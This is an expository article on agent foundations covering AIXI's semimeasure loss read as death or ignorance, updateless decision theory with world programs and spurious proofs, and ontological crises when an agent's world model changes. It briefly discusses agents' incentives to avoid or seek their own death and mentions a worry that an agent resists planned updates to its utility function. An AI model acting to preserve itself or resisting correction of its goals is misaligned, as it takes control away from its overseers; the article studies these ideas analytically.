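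The loss affects how an agent should add up its rewards. Hutter's original formula for AIXI includes only programs that print every input up to the last step $m$. If $m$ is 10, a program that prints nine large rewards and then stops contributes nothing. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) calls the corresponding definition for endless lifetimes the iterative value function and describes it as a natural adaptation of the search methods used in games. But *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) shows that an agent using it doesn't maximise expected reward if its environment is a semimeasure. The recursive value function corrects this by counting each reward with the probability that the history lasts long enough to include it:

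$$V^\pi=\sum_{t=1}^\infty\sum_{h_t}\gamma_t\,r_t\,\nu^\pi(h_t)$$

Here $h_t$ is a history of $t$ steps, $\gamma_t$ is the discount at step $t$, and $\nu^\pi(h_t)$ is the probability of that history if the agent follows policy $\pi$.

Wyeth and Hutter illustrate the recursive value with an environment they call "perilous". The agent chooses between a safe action with a reward of 1 and a risky one with a reward of 2. Each time it takes the risky action, there is a probability of 1/2 that the interaction ends before the reward arrives. The discount is $\gamma_t=2^{-t}$, so the rewards count for 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Always taking the safe action is worth

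$$\tfrac12+\tfrac14+\tfrac18+\ldots=1$$

The risky reward at step $t$ arrives with probability $2^{-t}$, so always taking the risky action is worth

$$\sum_{t=1}^\infty 2\cdot2^{-t}\cdot2^{-t}=2\left(\tfrac14+\tfrac1{16}+\ldots\right)=\tfrac23$$

The agent should therefore choose the safe action. The iterative value of the risky policy would be 0, because the interaction almost certainly ends eventually and the agent would get no credit for what it had earned by then.

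### Missing probability as death

The recursive value adds nothing for steps after the interaction ends. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) interprets this ending as the agent's death. A policy needs a new input to select another action, so an agent that never receives one can't act again. The semimeasure loss is then the probability that the agent dies at the next step.

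One could also describe death as a state the agent can't leave, where it gets the same input forever. Martin and colleagues prove that, for the recursive value, the missing probability is equivalent to a probability of entering such a state with a reward of 0. This reward affects the agent's preferences even if no one explicitly specifies it.

If all rewards are non-negative, an agent that knows its environment avoids certain death whenever some other action has a positive value. If all rewards are negative, it seeks certain death whenever it can, because death's value of 0 is the best available. For example, subtracting 3 from both rewards in the perilous environment makes the safe policy worth −2 and the risky one −1/3, so the agent now prefers the risky policy. With ordinary probabilities, subtracting the same number from every reward in an endless interaction lowers the value of every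 policy equally, so the agent's choice doesn't change.

Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using this as a safety mechanism. An agent with negative rewards would destroy itself once it became capable enough, and its designers would not have to specify a condition that triggers its destruction. They acknowledge that a suicidal agent would itself be dangerous and that a safe way for it to end its existence would be hard to design. The mechanism also depends on death being worth 0. If the agent's model includes an explicit death state with a negative enough reward, the incentive to self-destruct disappears.

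The same problem affects goals about the world. Mennen's formula for a finite lifetime leaves out every program that stops printing before the last step, which has the same effect as giving those programs a utility of 0. For an agent that gets 1 if the lamp is on and 0 otherwise, 0 is the worst score, even if the lamp stays lit after the observations end. If every hour of darkness is worth −1, 0 is the best score, and the agent would prefer its observations to end. Wyeth and Hutter's most general agent avoids this by letting the designer assign a utility to each finite history, but the designer then has to choose a utility for each early ending.

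An agent that has to learn about its environment faces another difficulty, because it never observes its own death. Suppose it is equally unsure whether it is in the perilous environment or in a harmless one where the risky reward always arrives. The risky policy is worth 2/3 in the perilous environment and 2 in the harmless one, for an average of 4/3, so the agent takes the risk. If it survives ten times, its probability for the perilous environment falls from 1/2 to 1/1,025, but if it is in that environment, the next risky action is as dangerous as the first.

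Martin and colleagues prove that, while AIXI survives, its confidence in a risky environment never rises relative to its confidence in a harmless version of that environment. Its estimate of its probability of death on the path it follows goes to zero, but it can still assign a high probability of death to actions it never takes. If the agent in the example begins with a probability of 0.9 for the perilous environment, the safe policy is best. Safe actions give it no evidence about the risky action, so it keeps that probability forever.

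### Missing probability as ignorance

Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that semimeasure loss tends to coincide with death. A program can stop printing because it is a poor model, even if nothing happens to the agent. The sequence also might not stop when the agent dies. If someone destroys the agent's sensors and motors, a program might represent this as an endless series of blank observations that no action can change.

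They therefore propose treating the missing probability as ignorance. The agent has a credal set, which is a set of probability distributions it considers possible, instead of a single distribution. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes such sets as a simple way to represent uncertainty that no single distribution can express. For a semimeasure $\nu$, the set contains every distribution that gives each event at least the probability that $\nu$ gives it. If $\nu$ gives "on" 0.5 and "off" 0.2, the remaining 0.3 can be divided between them in any way, so the probability of "on" can be anything from 0.5 to 0.8.

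The Choquet integral, named after the mathematician Gustave Choquet, turns such a set into one number. For a utility function that is never negative, it is

$$\oint u\,d\nu=\int_0^\infty\nu(u\ge b)\,db$$

For each utility level $b$, the integral takes the lowest probability, across all distributions in the set, that utility is at least $b$. It then adds these probabilities over all levels. Suppose "on" is worth 3 and "off" is worth 1. Both outcomes are worth at least 1, so the probability is 1 for levels from 0 to 1. Only "on" is worth more than 1, so for levels from 1 to 3 the probability is the 0.5 for "on". The integral is therefore 1 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 2.

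This equals the expected utility under the worst distribution in the set, which assigns all the missing probability to "off", giving 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 2. An agent that uses the Choquet integral therefore chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected utility. The death reading, which assigns utility 0 to the missing probability, would give 0.5 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.7.

Wyeth and Hutter prove that the Choquet integral of the discounted rewards equals the recursive value if there are finitely many possible rewards and the smallest is 0. The worst possible continuation after the predictions stop is then a reward of 0 forever, which the death reading also assumes. More generally, the Choquet integral equals an ordinary expected utility in which each history that stops early gets the utility of its worst possible continuation.

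The equivalence fails if 0 isn't a possible reward. In the perilous environment, the lowest reward is 1, so the worst continuation after the predictions stop is a reward of 1 forever. Let $V$ be the Choquet value of the risky policy. With probability 1/2, the agent gets a reward of 2, discounted to 1, and then faces the same problem at half the value. Otherwise it gets the worst continuation, which is worth 1 in total:

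$$V=\tfrac12\left(1+\tfrac12V\right)+\tfrac12\cdot1=\tfrac43$$

This is more than the safe policy's value of 1, so the agent takes the risky action. Its choice now depends on the list of possible rewards, including any that would never occur. If the designer adds 0 to that list, the risky policy is worth 2/3 again and the agent returns to the safe action.

In exchange, the Choquet value ranks policies the same way wherever the designer places the zero of the reward scale. Subtracting 3 from both rewards changes the values from 1 and 4/3 to −2 and −5/3, and the agent still prefers the risky policy.

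The Choquet value is also easier to approximate. If the utility function is continuous, non-negative and lower semicomputable, and the environment is lower semicomputable, then the Choquet value is lower semicomputable for the best policy and for any lower semicomputable policy. As a computer finds more of the probability that $\nu$ gives to each history, it moves that probability from the worst possible continuation to one that is at least as good, so its estimate never falls. Under the death reading with negative rewards, the missing probability is instead assigned a utility of 0, the best possible score. Finding more of the probability can then lower the estimate, and the value generally isn't lower semicomputable.

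The practical gain is smaller, because the known results on approximating AIXI to within any chosen margin need only limit computability. The stronger property can still help show that AIXI*tl*, a computable version of AIXI with limits on time and program length, converges. Wyeth's post *AIXI with general utility functions* describes the work as an early conference paper without complete proofs.

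Wyeth and Hutter point out that viewing the gap as ignorance doesn't by itself justify assuming the worst. One argument for some pessimism is that an agent can't steer toward good outcomes where its model makes no predictions, so it should expect less there than where it can plan. But this argument supports expecting an ordinary outcome, which may be far better than the worst one.

### Renormalising the missing probability

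The most common alternative, Solomonoff normalisation, removes the gap by rescaling the available predictions at each step so that they add up to 1:

$$\nu_{\text{norm}}(o\mid ha)=\frac{\nu(o\mid ha)}{\sum_{o'}\nu(o'\mid ha)}$$

For the lamp, probabilities of 0.5 for "on" and 0.2 for "off" become about 0.71 and 0.29. In the perilous environment, the only input that can follow the risky action is a reward of 2, with probability 1/2. Rescaling raises this probability to 1. The risky policy is then worth

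$$\sum_{t=1}^\infty2\cdot2^{-t}=2$$

The safe policy is still worth 1, because it has no missing probability. Renormalising therefore reverses the choice that the recursive value recommended.

| Treatment of the missing probability | Always safe | Always risky | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| death | 1 | 2/3 | safe |
| ignorance, lowest possible reward 0 | 1 | 2/3 | safe |
| ignorance, lowest possible reward 1 | 1 | 4/3 | risky |
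| renormalised | 1 | 2 | risky |

The values for the risky policy differ only because the agent makes different assumptions about reward after the predictions stop. If it assumes a constant reward $w$ from then on, the risky policy is worth $2(1+w)/3$. Death corresponds to $w=0$, and renormalising gives the same value here as $w=2$. The two policies are equally good at $w=1/2$.

If the interaction ends, an agent that renormalises gets 2/3 on average when it could have had 1. If the program has merely stopped predicting and rewards of 2 keep arriving, an agent that treats the gap as death gets 1 when it could have had 2. The semimeasure is the same in both cases, so the designer can't use it to decide which mistake to risk. Wyeth and Hutter leave open whether some form of normalisation has a good philosophical justification.

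## Goals defined on the output of a known program

AIXI and its variants have to guess which program produces their observations. In 2009 and 2010, several writers on LessWrong studied an agent that knows the program that is its world and has a goal about that program's output. The program contains the agent's decision procedure, so the program needs no outside input.

The approach began with Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), which asks what follows if an agent's decision algorithm $S$ returns one output rather than another. In AIXI's formula, the environment reads the action from a tape, so the action enters the world at one known point. Dai instead counts every logical consequence of the output. If a program runs $S$ as one of its parts, that part returns the chosen output. If a program runs a different algorithm $S'$, the choice also determines what $S'$ returns, provided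 that $S'$ always returns the same output as $S$ or only the first bit of it. Dai treats the physical universe as a very large program with $S$ somewhere inside it, so a preference about the universe becomes a preference about how this program runs.

### Newcomb's problem as a program

In Newcomb's problem, an agent faces a clear box that holds 1,000 and a closed box. It can take the closed box alone or both boxes. A reliable predictor has already put 1,000,000 in the closed box if it expected the agent to take only that one, and otherwise left it empty. The argument for taking both is that this adds 1,000 whatever the closed box holds. The argument for taking only the closed box is that agents who do so get 1,000,000, while those who take both get 1,000.

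Slepnev (2010), in *What a reduction of "could" could look like*, turns the problem into a world program, which is a program whose output is the outcome of a decision problem and which may contain the agent's own computation. If action 1 means taking the closed box and action 2 means taking both, it amounts to this:

```
def world():
    closed = 1000000 if agent() == 1 else 0
    clear  = 1000    if agent() == 2 else 0
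    return closed + clear
```

The agent's decision procedure, `agent()`, runs twice, once in the predictor's calculation and once when the agent acts. Neither `agent()` nor `world()` takes an input or uses random numbers, so `world()` has one fixed output.

Slepnev's agent has the source code of both programs. It searches all proofs up to a chosen length for statements of the form

$$\text{agent}()=a\;\Rightarrow\;\text{world}()=u$$

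The agent then takes the largest $u$ it has found and returns the corresponding action $a$. Here it finds two simple proofs. The first shows that if `agent()` returns 1, the closed box holds 1,000,000 and the clear box adds nothing, so the output is 1,000,000. The second shows that if `agent()` returns 2, the closed box is empty and the output is 1,000. The agent therefore takes one box and gets 1,000,000. Both proofs use only the text of `world()`, so the agent doesn't have to analyse its own code.

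It is surprising that this works. The agent can return only one action, so one of the two premises must be false, and an implication with a false premise is true whatever its conclusion. Since the agent returns 1, the statement "if the agent takes both boxes, the output is 5,000,000" is also true. But the agent acts on what it can prove, and it can't prove every true statement. If it proved this one, it would take both boxes, because 5,000,000 would be the highest output on offer. The actual output would then be 1,000, which would make the statement false. A proof system that proves only true statements therefore can't prove it.

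A proof of a small wrong figure, such as 42 for taking both boxes, would cause the same problem. Together with the correct figure of 1,000, it would imply that taking both boxes is impossible. Anything follows from an impossible premise, so a few more steps would complete the proof of 5,000,000, if the length limit allows them.

To go through this argument itself and conclude in advance that it will take one box, the agent would have to know that its proof system is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency.

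### Finding dependence that the code doesn't show

For the program above, a simpler method gives the same answer. The agent could replace every call to `agent()` with 1, run the program, do the same with 2 and compare the results. This works only if the agent can see every place where its decision matters. Nesov (2010), in *Controlling Constant Programs*, changes the predictor's line:

```
def world2():
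    closed = 1000000 if agent2() == 1 else 0
    clear  = 1000    if agent()  == 2 else 0
    return closed + clear
```

The predictor now runs `agent2()`, a program that always returns the same output as `agent()` but whose code may be very different. If the agent substitutes constants only where its own name appears, it treats the content of the closed box as some fixed amount $c$. Taking one box then scores $c$ and taking both scores $c+1000$, so it takes both and gets 1,000. An agent that searches for proofs can use the fact that the two programs agree. It derives `agent2() == 1` from `agent() == 1`, then derives that the closed box is full, so it takes one box as before.

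Nesov advises against stating the dependence on the action as part of the problem, even when this looks natural. Suppose the world program receives the action as an explicit input but uses it only in the line for the clear box. The problem hasn't changed, but the input now looks like the only thing the agent controls. Nesov suggests replacing the input with `agent()` and letting the agent rediscover everything that depends on its decision. He calls this ambient control, since an agent can influence the outcome through any part of the program whose behaviour follows logically from its choice.

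The same reasoning applies to a prisoner's dilemma between two agents in separate rooms, each with a lamp and one spare bulb. A bulb burns for one hour in its owner's lamp and for three hours in the other lamp, and each agent wants only light in its own room. If an agent takes the other's choice as given, it always gets one more hour of light by keeping its bulb, so both keep their bulbs and each room gets one hour. If each agent can prove that the other's program returns the same output as its own, it can also prove that keeping yields one hour and sending yields three, so both send their bulbs. This cooperation depends entirely on the proof that the programs agree.

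### Counterfactual mugging

Dai's own design also covers an agent that is unsure which program it lives in. The designer gives it a list of programs $P_1,P_2,\ldots$ and a utility function on the complete list of their execution histories $E_1,E_2,\ldots$, which record everything each program does. On receiving an input, the agent returns

$$Y^*=\arg\max_Y\sum_{E_1,E_2,\ldots}P_Y(E_1,E_2,\ldots)\,U(E_1,E_2,\ldots)$$

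Here $P_Y$ gives the agent's probabilities for how the programs run if it returns $Y$ on that input. If what the agent wants in each program doesn't depend on what happens in the others, $U$ splits into a weighted sum, and the weights act like the probabilities of living in each program. $U$ can also express goals that don't split this way. An agent that wants the lamp lit in at least one of two programs gives the same utility to one lit lamp as to two, which no weighted sum of separate utilities can do.

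This design gives an unusual answer to counterfactual mugging. According to the *Timeline of decision theory*, Nesov introduced this problem in March 2009, five months before Dai's post. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for 100. After tails, the predictor gives the agent 10,000 only if it calculates that the agent would have paid after heads. The coin has landed heads, and the agent must decide whether to pay.

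We can write this as two world programs with a weight of one half each. The agent now receives an observation, and `predict` is the predictor's calculation of what the agent would do:

```
def heads():
    return -100 if agent("heads") == "pay" else 0

def tails():
    return 10000 if predict("heads") == "pay" else 0
```

| Answer to "heads" | `heads()` | `tails()` | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
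| pay | −100 | 10,000 | 4,950 |
| refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent pays, and this is right even if the predictor is imperfect. If the predictor expects payment with probability $p$ from an agent that pays and $q$ from one that refuses, paying gains $5{,}000(p-q)-50$, which is positive when $p$ exceeds $q$ by more than one percentage point.

An agent that conditions on what it has seen would rule out the tails program and keep its 100, even though it would have agreed to pay before the toss. *Updateless Decision Theory*, an article in LessWrong's wiki, describes this inconsistency in the two most common decision theories, causal decision theory (which ranks actions by what they cause) and evidential decision theory (which ranks them by what they would be evidence for). The inconsistency gives an agent a reason to rewrite itself before the toss, which carries its own risks. Dai's agent keeps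 the tails program in its calculation throughout, and his approach later became known as updateless decision theory, or UDT. *Another attempt to explain UDT* (2010) says the agent acts as if it were all of its copies at once, so finding out which one it is does not change what it does.

Such an agent can still learn from experience. Dai illustrates this with an urn that holds five red and five white balls. The agent states a probability of red before each draw, and its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour that came out. Its answer after a first red ball doesn't affect the score in runs that begin with a white ball, so only runs that begin with a red ball determine which answer is best. The second ball is also red in 4/9 of those runs, so the best answer is 4/9, the same as a Bayesian update would give. The two methods give different answers about the coin because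 the agent's answer to "heads" also changes what happens after tails.

Dai's formula chooses an output only for the input at hand. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, presents the later version, in which the agent picks a complete mapping $f$ from inputs to outputs before it receives any input:

$$EU(f)=\sum_E M(f,E)\,U(E)$$

$M(f,E)$ is the probability that the programs run as $E$ describes if the agent implements $f$, a mapping from inputs to answers. When an input arrives, the agent looks up its answer in $f$. Choosing the whole mapping at once matters when copies have to coordinate. Suppose two copies receive the inputs 1 and 2, each controls one lamp, and the goal is to have exactly one lamp lit. The mapping "on for 1, off for 2" achieves this. An agent that considers input 1 alone has no reason to prefer either answer until it knows its answer to input 2, and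 if both copies break the tie in the same way, they fail.

*On Functional Decision Theory* (2018) disputes that an agent should still act on the best policy after it has seen more. It criticises functional decision theory, a close relative of UDT developed by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, using a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. Someone who sees the million is certain to get 1,000 more by taking both boxes than by taking one. The article therefore defends taking both, even though most people who reason this way find the second box empty. Both sides can agree that the policy of taking one box earns 1,000,000 and the policy of taking both earns 1,000, but they disagree about whether rationality applies to the policy or to the choice in front of the full box. A designer has good reason to judge by policy, because a designer picks the agent's policy before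 the agent sees anything, but that doesn't settle what someone already looking at the million should do.

### Preference as a set of axioms

In Slepnev's programs, utility is just the number that `world()` returns. Nesov generalised this in a second post in 2010. He starts from an ordinary mathematical theory, such as Peano arithmetic (the standard axioms for the natural numbers), and adds two constants. $A$ is the action the agent actually takes, and $U$ is the utility that actually results. One set of axioms describes the agent's program and so fixes $A$. A separate set fixes $U$, and Nesov calls this set the agent's preference. The agent then looks for proofs of statements of the form

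$$A=a\;\Rightarrow\;U=u$$

which he calls moral arguments.

Preference in this sense is a description of a single number. The agent's choice depends on how the axioms describe that number, not on the number itself. When an agent takes one box, `world()` returns 1,000,000, as does a program that consists only of the line `return 1000000`. But an agent with the second program as its preference has no reason to prefer one action over another, because it can prove the same utility for every action.

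The agent has to derive its utility function, which Nesov defines as a function $F$ that meets two requirements. The agent can prove that $F(A)=U$, and for every possible action $a$ it can prove $F(a)=u$ for some definite value $u$. In Newcomb's problem, $F(1)=1{,}000{,}000$ and $F(2)=1{,}000$. Without the second requirement, a function that returns $U$ for every action would qualify, and it would be useless to an agent that doesn't know the value of $U$. If the agent can't rule out any action by proof, only one $F$ meets both requirements. If two functions met them but gave different values for an action $a$, the agent could prove that taking $a$ would make $U$ equal to both values, and therefore that it never takes $a$.

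The axioms don't have to describe a program or mention the agent. For the lamp, they could state:

- $U$ is 1 if the lamp is lit and 0 if it isn't.
- The lamp is lit if and only if the caretaker has changed the bulb.
- The caretaker changes the bulb if and only if `agent2()` returns "repair".

If the agent can prove that `agent2()` returns $A$, it derives $F(\text{repair})=1$ and $F(\text{cover})=0$. The sensor doesn't appear in the axioms, so covering it has no value. The axioms also don't assign a utility to the world in which the agent covers the sensor. Nesov sees this as an advantage, because the designer has to define utility only for the actual world and the agent's proofs supply the comparison with the alternatives. The designer still needs axioms that pick out the right number, which is easy for this lamp only because the example specifies the complete chain of causes.

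### When the agent proves what it will do

The method relies on the agent not knowing its own decision. Suppose the agent in Newcomb's problem has proved that it will take both boxes. Taking one box is then impossible, so the agent can prove that taking one box leads to any utility, including 0 and $10^{100}$.

This can't happen to an agent that acts on the largest figure it finds, as long as it still has time to use the proof. It would find the absurdly large figure for taking one box, take one box, and so refute what it had proved. But an agent that stops at the first proof for each action can find "one box yields 0" before it finds the true figure. It then takes both boxes, which makes "one box yields 0" true because its premise, that the agent takes one box, is false.

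*UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) shows how an agent can reach this point by valid reasoning. The agent chooses between an action that yields 5 and one that yields 10. The argument uses Löb's theorem. If Peano arithmetic or a similar system proves "if $\varphi$ is provable, then $\varphi$", it also proves $\varphi$. Let $\varphi$ be the statement that the agent takes 5.

1. Suppose $\varphi$ is provable. Then it is also provable that the agent doesn't take 10.
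2. It follows that "taking 10 yields 0" is provable, because its premise is impossible.
3. If the agent tests the figure 0 for that action before it tests 10, it finds this proof first and records 0.
4. The agent compares 5 with 0 and takes 5, so $\varphi$ is true.

These steps prove that if $\varphi$ is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, $\varphi$ is therefore provable, and the agent takes 5. The third step works only if the agent knows the order of its own search. Benson-Tilsen's general result implies that, ignoring ties, the agent ends up with 5 exactly when the first figure it tests for the better action is lower than both 5 and the first figure it tests for the worse one.

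Checking every proof doesn't prevent this. In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012), Slepnev describes an agent that acts on a proof from a separate search program only if the proof is valid. Let $X$ be the statement "taking 5 yields 5, and doing anything else yields at most 5". If the search program finds a proof of $X$, the agent takes 5, the world program returns 5, and $X$ is true. Since $X$ is true if it is provable, $X$ is provable by Löb's theorem. The search program finds the proof, and the agent passes up the 10.

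Slepnev's search program is designed to find this proof, but he points out that a program without that design could find it by accident. Suppose the world program runs a long calculation before it returns 10. A proof that taking 10 is better has to work through the whole calculation, while the proof of $X$ need not. A search that starts with the actions likely to have the shortest proofs may therefore find the proof of $X$ first.

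### Playing chicken with the universe

*A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (Slepnev 2011) builds a complete agent around a repair that Nesov proposed. Before it considers any utilities, the agent checks whether its proof system proves $A\neq a$ for some action $a$, and if so, it immediately takes that action. Slepnev calls this playing chicken with the universe. A system that proves only truths will never prove $A\neq a$, because the agent would then make the statement false.

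In Newcomb's problem, the agent can now prove only the correct figures. If it could prove a second figure for either action, the two figures together would show that the action is impossible, and the rule excludes such a proof. The agent therefore takes one box, and no longer needs to search in a particular order.

Benson-Tilsen gets the same effect from an agent that tests the highest possible utility first for every action. If such an agent could prove that it won't take some action, it would credit that action with the highest utility. It would then take an action with this false credit, despite having proved that it wouldn't. Agents of this type can find any proof that exists, and Benson-Tilsen shows that no other search order guarantees them the best outcome.

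With this repair, Slepnev's agent consults a halting oracle to learn whether a statement has any proof, which no computer can do in general. It could use a limit on proof length instead, but the world program doesn't determine what the limit should be. Later formulations in provability logic don't need the explicit rule, and a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of bounded length lets the agent work without the oracle. The agent also gives up if it can't prove a utility for one of its actions. In the discussion of his post, Slepnev considered games between agents with different algorithms moderately difficult, and he had no solution for games with unequal payoffs.

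Benson-Tilsen finds it unsatisfactory that the agent sabotages its knowledge of itself, and leaves open whether an agent able to edit its own code would keep the rule. The rule can also distort the comparison it is meant to protect. Suppose leaving a building alone keeps five lamps lit. Repairing the wiring lights ten, unless it is provable that the agent won't repair it, in which case repairing lights none. A sound system can't prove that the agent won't repair the wiring, so repairing it would in fact light ten lamps. But by another application of Löb's theorem, the agent can prove that if it repairs the wiring, the chicken rule made it do so, and therefore its refusal was provable. It concludes that repairing would light no lamps, so it leaves the building alone and gets five. One could call this problem unfair, since the outcome depends on what is provable about the agent as well as on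 what it does, but a world that contains predictors may still include such problems.

Some commenters suggested instead that the agent act at random with a tiny probability, so that no action is ever impossible. Slepnev objected that all copies of the agent would have to make the same random choice. In Newcomb's problem, for example, suppose the agent normally takes one box, and the predictor's copy makes its random choices independently. When the agent randomly takes both boxes, the copy has almost certainly taken one, so the closed box is full and the agent gets 1,001,000. Judging by these cases, the agent would conclude that taking both boxes is better and switch to that policy, which earns 1,000.

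### What a physical agent would lack

Nobody has the source code of the physical world, so an agent might instead assign weights to many candidate programs, as Dai's design allows. It would then need a utility for each program, which raises the same difficulties as Mennen's proposal. Dai lists as a major open problem how to faithfully translate human preferences about the universe into preferences about programs.

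Even with the source code, the search for proofs would take too long. An alphabet of 50 symbols allows about $10^{170}$ strings of 100 symbols, and a fully formal proof about a realistic program would be far longer than 100 symbols. Slepnev accepted that his method was completely impractical, and suggested that a more realistic agent might accept proofs from elsewhere, such as books on game theory. His later example shows that whoever supplies the proofs can steer the agent towards a worse action, even if every proof is valid.

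The agent therefore has to act on mathematical claims that it can neither prove nor refute. Suppose the success of the lamp's repair depends on the result of a calculation too long to finish. The result is already fixed, but the agent may reasonably give success a probability of 0.8. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow this, because it requires a probability of 1 for everything that follows from the axioms. Dai assigned the task of estimating such probabilities to a "mathematical intuition" module and left open how it should work.

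Attaching probabilities to the implications that Slepnev's agent proves isn't enough. Suppose the agent thinks it will choose "repair" with probability 0.01, and that a repair would leave the lamp dark with probability 0.2. The implication "if I repair, the lamp will be lit" is false only if the agent repairs and the lamp stays dark, which has a probability of 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002. So the implication has a probability of 0.998. By the same calculation, "if I repair, the lamp will stay dark" has a probability of 1 − 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.992. Both are almost certain because the agent probably won't repair.

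The agent needs the conditional probability of a lit lamp given "repair", which is still 0.8. To calculate it, the agent divides by the probability that it will repair, which fails if that probability is 0. The problem of spurious proofs thus returns as the problem of conditioning on impossible events. The natural version of the chicken rule is to take any action that has probability 0. Benson-Tilsen warns that under one way of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, this rule may only make the probability of such actions infinitely small instead of 0. He hoped that a theory of reasoning without knowledge of all logical consequences would provide a way to avoid this problem.

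Such a theory would have to do more than keep the agent's beliefs close to the truth. A commenter on Slepnev's 2010 post described a world program that returns 1,000 for action 1 and 5 for action 2. Suppose the agent's intuition module assigns 99 percent probability to each of the statements "action 1 yields 1" and "action 2 yields 5". The agent takes action 2 and gets 5. Both statements are then true, the first because the agent never took action 1. Checking whether the module's claims were true would therefore not reveal the problem.

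## Keeping a goal when the world model changes

A utility function on hidden states assigns a number to each state of one particular model. An agent that keeps learning may replace that model with one that has different states. The old utility function assigns no values to the new states, so the agent can't use it to rank its actions. The objects, states and properties that a world model uses make up its ontology, and *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this situation an ontological crisis.

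The standard illustration is Arbital's diamond-making agent. Suppose its first model lists atoms, labels each with an element, and records the bonds between them, so its utility function can count the atoms that belong to diamonds. The agent then adopts a model of protons, neutrons and electrons, with no "carbon" label and no list of bonds. A chemist would translate "carbon atom" as "nucleus with six protons", but the utility function doesn't include that rule. The new model also distinguishes carbon nuclei by their number of neutrons, which the old one didn't. Most have six and about one in a hundred has seven, so the translation must specify whether both kinds count.

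The agent can't avoid the problem by giving 0 to every state its utility function doesn't recognise. Suppose it is 99.9 percent sure of the new model. Machine A would make ten diamonds under the old model and none under the new one, while machine B would make five under either. If all states of the new model count as 0, A's expected utility is 0.001 × 10 = 0.01 and B's is 0.001 × 5 = 0.005. The agent chooses A, although it is almost certain that A would make no diamonds.

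### Matching the states of two models

De Blanc uses two finite models, an old one $O_0$ and a new one $O_1$, with the same actions and observations. Each is a POMDP without a reward, where $T^x$ gives the probabilities of the next hidden state after action $x$, and $A$ gives the probabilities of the observations in each state.

To transfer the goal, de Blanc looks for a map $\phi$ that gives, for each new state $s$, the probabilities of the old states that match it. The new state inherits the average of their utilities:

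$$U_1(s)=\sum_{s'}\phi(s'\mid s)\,U_0(s')$$

The map $\phi$ should depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the names of their states. If the models differ only in those names, $\phi$ should match each state exactly to its counterpart. If the models are nearly the same, the match should be nearly exact.

De Blanc therefore adds a second map $\psi$ from old states to new ones, and chooses both maps so that each model can simulate the other. Translating the present state into the old model with $\phi$, applying action $x$ there, and translating the result back with $\psi$ should give nearly the same prediction as applying $x$ in the new model. The two models should also agree about observations.

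The measure of disagreement is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_i P_i\ln(P_i/Q_i)$. It is 0 if $Q$ equals $P$ and infinite if $Q$ rules out something that $P$ allows. With the divergences added up over all starting states, the maps should minimise

$$\sum_x D(T_1^x\,\|\,\psi T_0^x\phi)+D(A_1\,\|\,A_0\phi)+\sum_x D(T_0^x\,\|\,\phi T_1^x\psi)+D(A_0\,\|\,A_1\psi)$$

The formula printed in the paper has an extra map in each of the two observation terms, so the matrix dimensions don't match. The version here follows the paper's explanation in words.

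De Blanc tries the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four locations. It can move left or right, it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five locations. A program that started from random maps and improved them step by step found several different solutions. The best of ten runs gave this match:

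| New location | Matching old locations | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 (weight 0.503) or 3 (weight 0.496) | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 (right end) | 1 |

The agent goes to the right end, as most people would expect. De Blanc also points out that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers it. This holds for the four old locations, which come back with probabilities of at least 0.85, but less well for the new ones, since the middle location comes back as itself with a probability of only 0.28.

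The example is also easy because the right end has its own observation in both models. If the goal had been to stand at old location 2, new location 2 would get a utility of 1 and the middle location about 0.5, and it is hard to judge by intuition whether those values are correct.

De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. The method also doesn't cover agents whose sensors or motors change, models with time steps of different lengths, or continuous models. He imagines that in practice designers would write the goal for one model they understand, then have a program translate it into a family of models before they switch the agent on. The agent would then have a utility function for every model in the family from the start, which would avoid the conflict Hibbard worried about, where an agent resists planned updates to its utility function.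 This approach wouldn't help with a model outside the family.

### A lamp with three states

Suppose that in the agent's old model, the lamp is either "off", with utility 0, or "on", with utility 1, and a sensor always reads its state correctly. The agent then learns that the lamp can be dark, dim or bright. The sensor always reads "off" when the lamp is dark and "on" when it is bright, but when the lamp is dim it reads "on" 60 percent of the time.

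If we consider only the observation terms, the best map matches a dim lamp to the old "on" with weight 0.6 and to "off" with weight 0.4. The dim lamp therefore gets a utility of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6, while a dark lamp gets 0 and a bright one gets 1. The transition terms could change the 0.6 weight.

This transfer can look smooth. Suppose a repair leaves the lamp bright half the time and dim half the time. Its expected utility is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8, the same as in the old model. The outcome the agent used to see as a failed repair was a dim lamp that the sensor missed.

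But 0.6 is the probability that a sensor reacts, and the translation uses it as a measure of how valuable a dim lamp is. An owner who needs light to read by may find a dim lamp worthless, while one who only wants to avoid tripping on the stairs may find it as good as a bright one. Suppose the agent can also install a new lamp, which will be bright with probability 0.75 and otherwise dark. The first owner would prefer the new lamp, which has an expected utility of 0.75 compared with 0.5 for the repair. The second would prefer the repair, which has an expected utility of 1 compared with 0.75 for the new lamp. De Blanc's map depends only on the models, so it is the same for both owners, and the agent repairs the lamp for both.

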